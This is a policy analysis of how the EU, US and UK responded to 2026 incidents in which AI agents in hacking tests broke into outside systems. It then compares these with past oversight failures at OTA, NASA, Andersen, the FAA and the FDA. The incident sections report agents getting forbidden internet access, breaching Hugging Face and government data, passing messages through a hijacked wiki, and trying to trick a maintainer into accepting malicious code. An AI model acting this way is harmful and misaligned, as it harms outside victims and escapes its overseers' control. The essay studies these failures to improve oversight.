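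| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 8 days |
| Agents in AISI's own test target outsiders | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | 3 days |

A public authority was not the first to notice any of the companies' cases. Anthropic looked for break-ins only because OpenAI had announced one. It began reviewing its old tests on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and had found three incidents by the next day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. After a much larger search, Anthropic counted four incidents and found no others as serious.

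OpenAI missed an early warning. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in late May one of its teams saw agents getting forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious the problem was. The company made repairs and restarted the tests, and within a week agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already had the information it needed, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the failure.

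### Telling the authorities

Of the three governments, only the EU required reports of serious AI incidents, so the companies largely decided for themselves whom to tell in Washington and London.

In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before going public. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained about OpenAI's case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported. Both statements can be true if the Commission did not tell Parliament.

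It is unclear whether the companies told the Commission quickly enough. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which both have signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. If that deadline applied to Anthropic's incidents and began when the company found them on 24 July, Anthropic had until 29 July to report them. It published its account on 30 July, and the officials did not say which day it told them.

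The Commission was also vague about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used to pass messages to one another. It confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not give the date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed the incident on 5 September.

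Australia waited much longer to hear about its own incident. OpenAI emailed a public government inbox on 10 September, 84 days after its model entered the systems and about four weeks after the company found out (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026)). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its early findings sooner. The Australian agency then took five days to alert the country's cyber intelligence service and 12 days to contact OpenAI, so earlier notice might not have led to a quick response.

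*Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House science office had been briefed on the Hugging Face case by 23 July. The public did not learn until late September that federal agencies were among the targets. According to DiMolfetta's *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (2026), OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website.

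### What the three governments did

| 2026 | EU | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Talks to both companies | Two representatives introduce a shutdown bill (23 July); Trump says he is "looking at controls" (29 July) | AISI stops its own faulty test (28 July) |
| August | Gains power to compel answers (2 August) and detailed procedures (10 August) | Previews voluntary testing to AI companies (4 August) | |
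| September | Confirms its first formal requests for information | Signs a voluntary pact with AI companies (29 September) | AI minister keeps interventions "under consideration" (23 September) |
| October | Convenes its scientific panel (9 October); requests to OpenAI and Anthropic become public (14 October) | Plans to move testing officials to the White House | MPs question companies and officials (13 October) and announce an inquiry (14 October) |
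| November | | Justice Department creates an AI task force | Committee lists ten gaps (18 November); prime minister calls for international agreement (30 November) |
| December | Reportedly prepares formal investigations (4 December) | | |

### The EU before and after 2 August

The EU's response comes closest to an experiment, because its legal powers changed while its staff stayed much the same. On 31 July the Commission could ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information but couldn't fine them for refusing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission later found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

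This is good evidence that legal power made a difference, since a company that gives incomplete answers now risks a fine. It isn't conclusive, because the wiki and Australian cases had also come to light by then and might have led the Commission to press harder anyway.

The Commission did not respond quickly even with its new powers. In early December, four months after gaining them, it was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations might begin that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

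A shortage of experts may explain part of the delay. By July the Commission had proposed 38 more employees for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Without them, the office's small safety team could easily need weeks to check two companies' technical answers. But requesting the information takes few people, so staffing is a poor explanation for any delay before the requests went out.

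Fear of American retaliation may also have discouraged the EU from acting. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google that summer, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission nevertheless moved towards investigating two leading American AI companies, which is evidence against a general lack of will.

### Does the AI Act cover a test?

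The Commission also had a legal reason to be cautious. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both companies' tests. The duty to report serious incidents begins only when a model is on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it never meant to release.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Under this reading, a company that sells powerful models would also have to manage the dangers it creates while developing them. The exemption looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, which also took part in the break-in.

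There are good reasons to exempt research. If Northgate had to meet every duty in the Act before each experiment on Heron, it might run fewer safety tests and learn less about what Heron can do. But if Heron escaped during a test, its victims would suffer the same harm whether or not Northgate had started selling it. Companies also tend to remove safeguards for such tests, so a broad exemption would leave the AI Office powerless when a model is unusually dangerous. These are strong reasons for the Act to cover escapes, though the Court of Justice might find that the current text doesn't cover them.

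If the lawyers are right, the EU's problem is a missing power rather than a lack of staff or will.

### The American response

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to do so. It would also require incident reports (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)).

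The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so its sponsors had already seen a need for such a power. In August, Lieu's office reported that he had called on Congress to pass the bill that year.

The Trump administration had shown in June that it could act without a new law. It blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over "national security concerns" and restored access several weeks later (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*). Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to block them.

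After the July incidents, the administration mostly chose voluntary measures. Trump said he was considering controls but did not want to restrict companies so much that China overtook them. In August, his national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, favoured a network of contacts that could respond quickly to a breach, rather than rules that the government writes on its own, according to CyberScoop.

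Comparing the US administration's responses in June and July is more informative than comparing the United States with the EU, because the administration's money, staff and legal powers barely changed between the two months. It had found a way to stop two models in June, so a complete lack of means can't explain its milder response in July, and political choice is a better explanation.

However, officials may have thought nothing urgent was left to stop, because OpenAI had already deactivated the research model and begun tightening its controls. An export law may also be of little use against a test inside an American company. The case for a lack of will would be much stronger if officials had known of a continuing danger and done nothing.

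Existing criminal law was a difficult alternative. In June, Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), but laws against computer break-ins are hard to apply when no person intended the break-in.

### The British response

AISI's specialists could not require OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over records. On 23 September the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote to the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

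Three weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from employees who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, then from four AI companies, AISI and senior officials. According to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, the officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. The committee then opened an inquiry with no fixed end so that it can return to unanswered questions.

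AISI couldn't compel the companies to answer because it lacked the legal powers. But the government can propose new powers at any time, so their absence doesn't explain why ministers still had no plan 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Twelve weeks that included the summer break is a short time to prepare a law on a difficult subject, so the delay is only moderate evidence of a lack of will.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The call itself gave British regulators no new power. An international agreement could still be more useful to Britain than a national law, because the companies and most of their computers are abroad.

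### When the overseer made the mistake

AISI caused an incident of its own in late July. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, giving them open internet access and removing some safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

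AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the test within about an hour, but the agents had been active since 25 July because nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. AISI's *Incident Report* also acknowledges that the institute had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

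A lack of money doesn't explain the open network access in AISI's hacking tests very well. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so it had the technology and knew how to use it. Its account resembles policy drift, because the practice stayed the same while the models became more dangerous. It fits normalisation of deviance less well, because open access was standard for hacking tests and staff were not breaking a rule.

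AISI also had a recent warning, since OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July after finding signs of trouble, and AISI might have avoided its incident by pausing at the same time. But AISI may have thought the risks were different, because OpenAI's agents had got past controls, whereas AISI had opened the connection deliberately.

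AISI says it is making these changes:

- It is adding network controls to its hacking tests, and staff must now justify any internet access.
- It is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.
- It is adding checks that tasks are solvable in the intended way, because some faulty instructions had led agents to believe that they weren't.
- It is searching old tests for similar behaviour. It had scanned about 40,000 records when iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* appeared.

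The quick detection and frank account count in AISI's favour, but they also show that an overseer needs oversight itself. AISI planned to have METR review the incident independently.

### How well each explanation fits

The ratings are judgements about the public record, and new documents could change them. The row on decay covers the companies and AISI as well as the governments.

| Explanation | EU | United States | Britain |
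|---|---|---|---|
| Too few means | Moderate: small team, but requests are cheap | Weak: it had stopped two models in June | Weak: AISI had experts and suitable controls |
| Company influence | Weak: investigations are likely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Political choice | Weak | Fairly strong: voluntary measures after a forceful June | Moderate: no decision after 12 weeks |
| Missing infrastructure | Moderate: research may be exempt | Moderate: no federal duty to report | Strong: no power to compel |
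| Decay inside organisations | No clear evidence | Fairly strong at OpenAI: a warning in May had little effect | Moderate at AISI: an old practice outlived its justification |
| Nothing is eroding | Fairly strong: new powers in use | Weak | Moderate: more scrutiny, no new powers |

Company influence is the hardest explanation to test. The companies controlled most of the information. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI previewed the White House's testing framework on 4 August. Trump said of people in the industry, "I know many of these people. I don't want to restrict them". This shows that the companies had access and Trump's sympathy, but not that they changed a decision, and the administration had blocked Anthropic's models only weeks earlier.

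Legal powers predict the three governments' responses better than expertise does. Britain had the largest specialist team but could only ask questions, while the EU, with a much smaller team, demanded answers and prepared investigations. Three governments are too few to establish a general rule, though. Means and will are also hard to separate, since the EU's legislators chose in 2024 to create the powers it had in 2026.

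### What is still unknown

The date of the EU's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic is uncertain. Stanciuc puts them in October, but Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission had already confirmed a first round by early September, without naming the recipients. If both companies were in that round, the Commission used its new powers within about five weeks of gaining them. If not, it may have waited two months or more, which would strengthen the case that it hesitated.

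It is also unclear what American and British officials asked of the companies in private. A secret demand that OpenAI stop its tests, for example, would make the American response look much firmer. The Commission may not be able to fine a company for something that happened in July, before its power to impose fines took effect.

The total number of incidents is also unknown. Companies found most of the known cases by searching their own records, and outsiders found the German wiki by chance or persistence. OpenAI brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate the models' behaviour, but it chose them itself. An authority with access to the original records could check whether the companies' searches missed anything. The EU's investigations, if they open, may be the first chance to do so.

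## Which explanations past oversight failures support

Investigators of older oversight failures had access to emails, budgets and witnesses, which outsiders don't yet have for the AI incidents of 2026. Five American cases are useful for comparison because a different explanation comes to mind first in each.

| Case | Date | First explanation that comes to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Congress closes its technology office | 1995 | Political choice |
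| NASA loses the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia | 1986 and 2003 | Decay inside organisations |
| Arthur Andersen approves Enron's false accounts | 1997–2001 | A profession's conflict of interest |
| The aviation regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX | 2017 | Company influence |
| The drug regulator begins charging companies fees | 1992 | Too few means, which the fees would fix |

### The office that Congress closed

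Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so it would rely less on the president's experts for advice about new technology. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats governed it. In 1995, OTA had a budget of $21.3 million, close to its inflation-adjusted peak, and a limit of 143 permanent staff, though it also used many contractors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, it had produced about 750 reports and papers. Congress then stopped funding it, apart from $3.6 million to close it down.

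Republicans had just won both houses of Congress and promised to shrink the government. Their leaders argued that closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would save money and that the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions, could probably take over many of OTA's duties, as *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* noted at the time.

Saving money is a weak explanation for Congress's decision to close OTA. The federal government spent about $1.5 trillion that year, roughly 70,000 times OTA's budget. Representative Amo Houghton also proposed moving most of the office into CRS, cutting 50 of its 190 jobs and reducing its budget from $22 million to $15 million. Congress could have saved a third of the money and kept the work, but the final law closed the office.

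The argument about duplication did not hold up well either. CRS and Congress's auditor, GAO, would have needed staff to take over OTA's work, but Senator Daniel Inouye warned during the debate that both were likely to face cuts themselves. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) cites figures showing that Congress had cut CRS by 29% and GAO by 41% since 1985, although some of those cuts may have come before OTA closed. Congress did not ask GAO for a trial technology assessment until 2001, when it set aside up to $500,000 for one.

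Critics had a better argument when they said OTA was too slow. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and some arrived after Congress had decided. But the delays were a reason to ask for shorter reports, which OTA also produced.

Political choice therefore explains the closure best. The critics on record were mostly politicians, scholars and a think tank, so there is little sign of company influence. The motive is less clear. Some Republicans thought OTA was biased towards Democrats, particularly after it criticised President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. But Ron Packard, who led the effort to close it in the House, praised OTA's staff. He described the closure as "legislative rightsizing", so he may have wanted to shrink Congress more than to deprive it of expert advice.

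Congress took 24 years to rebuild part of the expertise it lost when the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in 1995. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office opened an office for science and technology with 49 analysts and plans for 140. Congress never repealed the law that founded OTA. The House voted in 2019 to give OTA $6 million, but the final budget included no money for it.

The replacement is not secure. In June 2025 a House committee approved a 49% cut to GAO's funding, according to *OTA*, a page by the campaign group CSRL. The vote did not make the cut law, but it shows how easily the rebuilt office could lose its money. A year later NSCEB, a congressional commission on biotechnology, drafted a bill to write GAO's technology office into law, according to its *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026). The commission also drafted the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), which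 would give Congress a science and technology adviser.

### NASA before Challenger

In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) warned that if the space shuttle were 98% reliable, NASA would have an even chance of losing one within 34 flights (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50). OTA estimated the shuttle's reliability at between 97% and 99%. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, a reliability of 98.2%.

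Challenger, the first space shuttle to be lost, broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts, because hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA had a safety organisation, but it was weak. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the headquarters office in charge of safety and quality had 20 staff, of whom one spent a quarter of their time on this work for the shuttle and another spent a tenth. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, the head of quality reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development.

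The commission found that NASA already had the data it needed. This type of joint had only one O-ring problem in the first nine flights, but more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, had one. Nobody put the figures together. In 1983 NASA had also stopped requiring its centres to report flight safety problems and trends to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. The night before the launch, NASA and the booster's manufacturer discussed by telephone whether it was too cold to launch safely, and nobody invited a safety engineer to the call.

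NASA had cut safety staff even though its total budget was about 16% higher in 1985 than in 1975 after inflation, so a general shortage of money doesn't explain this well. Its managers were also under pressure to launch more often, and after two dozen successful flights they treated an experimental vehicle as routine. The case strongly supports the view that oversight decays inside organisations, and the idea of normalisation of deviance came from it.

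### The same faults before Columbia

The commission told NASA to create a safety office that was independent of its other programmes and had direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office within weeks but didn't give it that authority. The safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. GAO criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it.

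NASA's shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power during the 1990s. Its workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and the number of civil servants working on it at headquarters fell from 120 to 12. In 1995 an advisory committee called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended that NASA reduce its safety organisation "without reducing safety". NASA's independent safety panel replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

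Pieces of insulating foam had been breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank since the early flights. The design did not allow for this, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters, and managers gave this event a lower priority than similar earlier ones. Three months later foam struck Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the damage, but managers did not think they were necessary. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, and its seven astronauts died.

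The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) that the weak safety organisation, schedule pressure and tolerance of unexpected faults had all come back since Challenger. It also blamed the White House and Congress, whose budgets had left NASA trying to do too much.

Columbia is a less clear test than Challenger because several explanations fit it. NASA was short of money, politicians had chosen to keep it that way, and the agency's habits had decayed. Unlike the budget cuts, the decay explains why managers were comfortable with foam strikes, which they had begun accepting about a decade before the deepest cuts.

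Investigators can also exaggerate how obvious the danger was, because they know which warning mattered. The Columbia board tried to avoid this by pointing out that NASA's engineers dealt with many faults on every flight, and that several safe flights usually followed each foam strike. NASA did stop launches, sometimes for months, when it found faults that looked more dangerous.

### How the Navy recovered

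The US Navy responded much better than NASA to a similar shock, the sinking of the nuclear submarine Thresher in April 1963 with 129 people on board. Within two months it started SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding. The Navy limited how deep each existing submarine could dive until inspectors had certified it again. No fully certified submarine has sunk since the programme began. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, had not received full certification.

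The Columbia board compared the Navy's arrangements with NASA's.

| | Navy submarine safety | NASA before Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Who can waive a safety requirement | A technical authority separate from the programme's managers | Often the programme itself |
| Who checks compliance | A separate organisation | Staff who depended on the programme |
| Effect of budget pressure | Relatively small | Managers had to weigh safety against cost and schedule |
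| Use of past accidents | Regular training about Thresher and Scorpion | No comparable training |

The Navy had learned more from the Challenger accident than NASA had. Its nuclear reactor office had taught more than 5,000 people about the accident since 1996. The office's director served for at least eight years, so he or she could remember why a rule existed.

Both organisations suffered a disaster, so a shock alone can't explain why the Navy recovered. The most important difference was probably that its safety engineers could say no to the managers responsible for costs and deadlines. NASA created a new office without that power. The comparison can't isolate the effect of that power, though, because the Navy could limit its submarines' dives and still use them, whereas NASA couldn't operate the shuttle in a similarly restricted way.

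The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verified rockets for the US Air Force before launch. About 2.9% of those launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones. The rockets and their payloads may have differed in other ways, so the checks probably don't explain the whole difference. But the Navy's record is good evidence that decay between accidents is not inevitable.

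### Enron's auditor

Before 2002, American accounting firms largely supervised themselves. The big firms reviewed each other's work every three years, and a board funded by the profession oversaw the system. None of the biggest firms had ever failed a review.

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which used partnerships to hide debts. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over about four years. It went bankrupt on 2 December. A month later the profession published its latest review of Andersen, which the rival firm Deloitte had conducted and Andersen had passed.

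Andersen had ample resources. It had about 85,000 employees, and Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for work other than the audit. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from decisions about the company.

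This sequence would be close to a smoking gun in process tracing, because it connects the client's pressure to a specific weakening of the check. A committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, concluded in February 2002 that Andersen had failed to meet its professional responsibilities. The board had an interest in blaming its auditor, but the evidence of how Bass was treated doesn't depend on the board's account.

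In 2000 Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tried to stop auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited. The large accounting firms lobbied hard against this, members of Congress pressured the SEC, and Levitt settled for a much weaker rule. Company influence therefore helps explain both why the conflict of interest lasted and why Andersen gave in to it.

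### A new regulator for auditors

In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom, another of Andersen's clients, admitted to an even larger fraud. Five weeks later President Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It gets its money mainly from a compulsory fee on those companies, so an audit firm can't reduce the board's budget after a bad inspection. The law also banned audit firms from doing most consulting for the companies they audit.

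The board seems to have improved audits. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in, which allowed the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) to compare auditors of US-listed companies by whether the board could inspect them. Those it could inspect reported more problems with their clients' internal controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. This is what we would expect if the inspections worked, though the countries that refused them may also have differed in other ways.

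This recovery supports the view that missing infrastructure matters. The SEC already had power over listed companies, but nobody outside the profession had regularly inspected their auditors. The scandals made Congress act, and the new board gave the reform a permanent staff and income.

The new system still had weaknesses. Companies continued to pay their own auditors, which could badly distort reports, as in the Gujarat experiment. In 2018 prosecutors charged former employees of KPMG, another large firm, over a scheme to obtain secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG had hired some of the people involved from the board.

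Andersen collapsed before the reform. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002 of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed documents about Enron, and most of its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly. By then the five largest audit firms had become four, which made it harder for prosecutors to threaten another with criminal charges.

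### Boeing employees doing the regulator's work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has far more experience than any AI regulator and clear legal power to ground aircraft. It has never done all the checks itself. Under a programme that began in the 2000s, it lets manufacturers choose some of their employees to examine designs on its behalf. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw roughly 1,500 such employees at Boeing.

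The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could trigger it by mistake. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

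The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the 737 MAX crashes to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but they drew on Boeing's own documents, and an international panel of aviation authorities had already found that the FAA did not properly understand MCAS when it approved the aircraft.

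Several explanations pass a reasonable test here:

- **Commercial pressure.** Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in a simulator. The investigators found that it avoided describing MCAS as a new, safety-critical system, partly to escape closer FAA scrutiny (Good Morning America).
- **Dependence on the company.** The employees who checked designs for the FAA received their salaries from Boeing. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of those who answered reported possible undue pressure.
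- **Company influence.** FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own experts in Boeing's favour, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports.
- **Too few means.** The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.
- **Political choice.** Congress had encouraged delegation for years, and passed a law to expand it a few weeks before the first crash.

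Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture helps separate some of these explanations. If FAA managers overruled their experts because Boeing pressed them to, that would count as capture. Boeing's withholding of information about MCAS is different, because a regulator that doesn't know about a danger hasn't chosen to favour the company. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. An honest and independent FAA might have made the same mistake, unless it had enough skilled staff to notice what Boeing was leaving out.

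Lack of skill also fits what happened between the crashes. After the first one, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The agency knew of the danger and had the power to act, so its decision is better evidence of poor judgement or a lack of will than of missing information.

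Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, denied that the certification system was broken but agreed that it could improve. The FAA kept the 737 MAX grounded for 20 months and did much more of the checking itself before letting it return. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the Boeing employees who do certification work on its behalf, and banned companies from interfering with them. But better certification of designs didn't solve the problems in Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it in place.

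### Drug reviewers with a deadline

In 1991, the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug. Patients who needed new treatments, particularly for AIDS, protested the delays, and companies disliked them too. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for each application. In return, the FDA accepted targets for how quickly it would decide.

The fees paid for hundreds of additional reviewers. By 2001 the average review took 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. This is some of the best evidence for the resource argument, because extra money clearly shortened reviews within a few years.

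But speed is only part of a reviewer's job. By 2008 the FDA had promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) examined whether such deadlines affected safety. They found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

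| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinues a form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

These estimates are very uncertain because few drugs have such problems. If 1% of the drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, the best estimate for drugs approved just before a deadline would be about 5%, but the data would also fit anything from 1.3% to 22%.

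One objection is that difficult drugs may take longer to review, but the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which should have been the most difficult. FDA officials also disputed the data in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published a larger study that again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. They suggested that the rush may cut short the final discussions.

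This is moderately good evidence that deadlines made some decisions worse, but much weaker evidence that fees made the FDA loyal to the companies. The fees and the deadlines arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate, and a company pays its fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. An agency with the same deadlines but ordinary government funding might well have made the same mistakes.

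Companies influence the arrangement, because the FDA negotiates the targets with them every five years. But patients and politicians wanted faster approvals too. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the average number of approvals with priority review had more than doubled since the 1992 law. In 2012 the FDA and the industry corrected the system without ending the fees, by agreeing to give reviewers two more months for the most novel drugs.

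### What the five cases have in common

The ratings below are judgements, and the NASA column covers both accidents.

| Explanation | OTA | NASA | Andersen | FAA | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few means | Fails | Partly passes, for Columbia | Fails | Partly passes | Passes for speed |
| Company influence | Little sign | Little sign | Passes | Partly passes | Unproven |
| Political choice | Passes | Partly passes, for Columbia | Partly passes | Partly passes | Partly passes |
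| Missing infrastructure | Fails | Partly passes | Passes | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| Decay inside organisations | Fails | Passes | Partly passes | Partly passes | Unproven |

No explanation fits every case. The view that nothing is eroding fits best over long periods, since the auditors' regulator and the FDA both ended up with more capacity than before. It fits poorly for OTA, because even a partial replacement took a quarter of a century.

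In three of the cases, the overseers depended on the people they oversaw. NASA's programmes paid for safety staff, Enron could dismiss Andersen, and Boeing employed the FAA's representatives. Drug companies and listed companies also pay for their overseers, but they can't stop paying after an unwelcome decision, as Enron could with Andersen, so payment alone does not seem to be the problem.

This pattern is plausible but not proven. Most of these cases are famous because they went badly, and many organisations with the same arrangements may never have had a disaster. For example, American airlines had an excellent safety record for years while the FAA delegated much of the checking to manufacturers' employees.

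### How far this applies to AI

In most of these cases, the evidence was hard to dispute, so investigators could show that oversight had failed. A shuttle broke up, Enron's profits vanished, and two new aircraft crashed within five months. Some AI failures, such as a model breaking into Hugging Face's computers, are just as clear, and people can recognize them without an agreed standard. But if Northgate's model Heron gives a would-be poisoner slightly better advice than a library would, experts may never agree whether the overseer was right to allow it.

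This also makes decay harder to detect. NASA's engineers could count damaged O-rings across 25 flights of the same basic design. Northgate may replace Heron before anyone has collected a comparable record, and the next model may fail in different ways. But a popular model can have more conversations in a day than the shuttle had flights in its history, so AI companies could find patterns quickly if someone had the job of looking for them.

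The speed of AI development also makes the FDA's review process hard to copy. Some frontier models are surpassed in less than the ten months a review would take. Shorter reviews could cause the deadline effect, especially under OpenAI's proposal to let a company release its model if CAISSI misses the deadline. When the FDA misses a target, the drug isn't automatically approved, so reviewers can still reject it after the target date.

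Regulators can approve products quickly and keep watching them afterwards. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that the FDA later took safety action on 36 of 52 cancer drugs it had given accelerated approval. Many such actions only add a warning, and the study doesn't show whether slower reviews would have caught the problems. An AI regulator could do something similar for a model that stays on its developer's computers, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

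Like AI, some other industries have only a few large companies. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, and four firms audit most large American companies. Regulators can inspect each company more closely when there are few of them, but punishing one is harder. When prosecutors found in 2005 that KPMG had sold illegal tax shelters, they settled for a fine and new controls rather than risk leaving only three large audit firms. A government that depends on a few AI developers for its defence might also hesitate to punish them.

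Delegation at the FAA is probably the closest parallel to current AI oversight, since developers do most of the testing of their own models. But Boeing's representatives had legal duties to a regulator that could ground the aircraft. Northgate's safety team has no such duties in most countries, so the comparison may make AI oversight look stronger than it is. The Navy's programme is a more distant parallel, because the Navy owned the submarines. A company could copy it by giving a safety office the power to block a release and a budget that the product managers don't control, but governments would need a law to impose that.

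OTA's history is most relevant to the House bill that would give CAISSI a permanent legal basis but leave its funding for later. OTA has had a permanent legal basis since 1972 but no money or staff since 1996.

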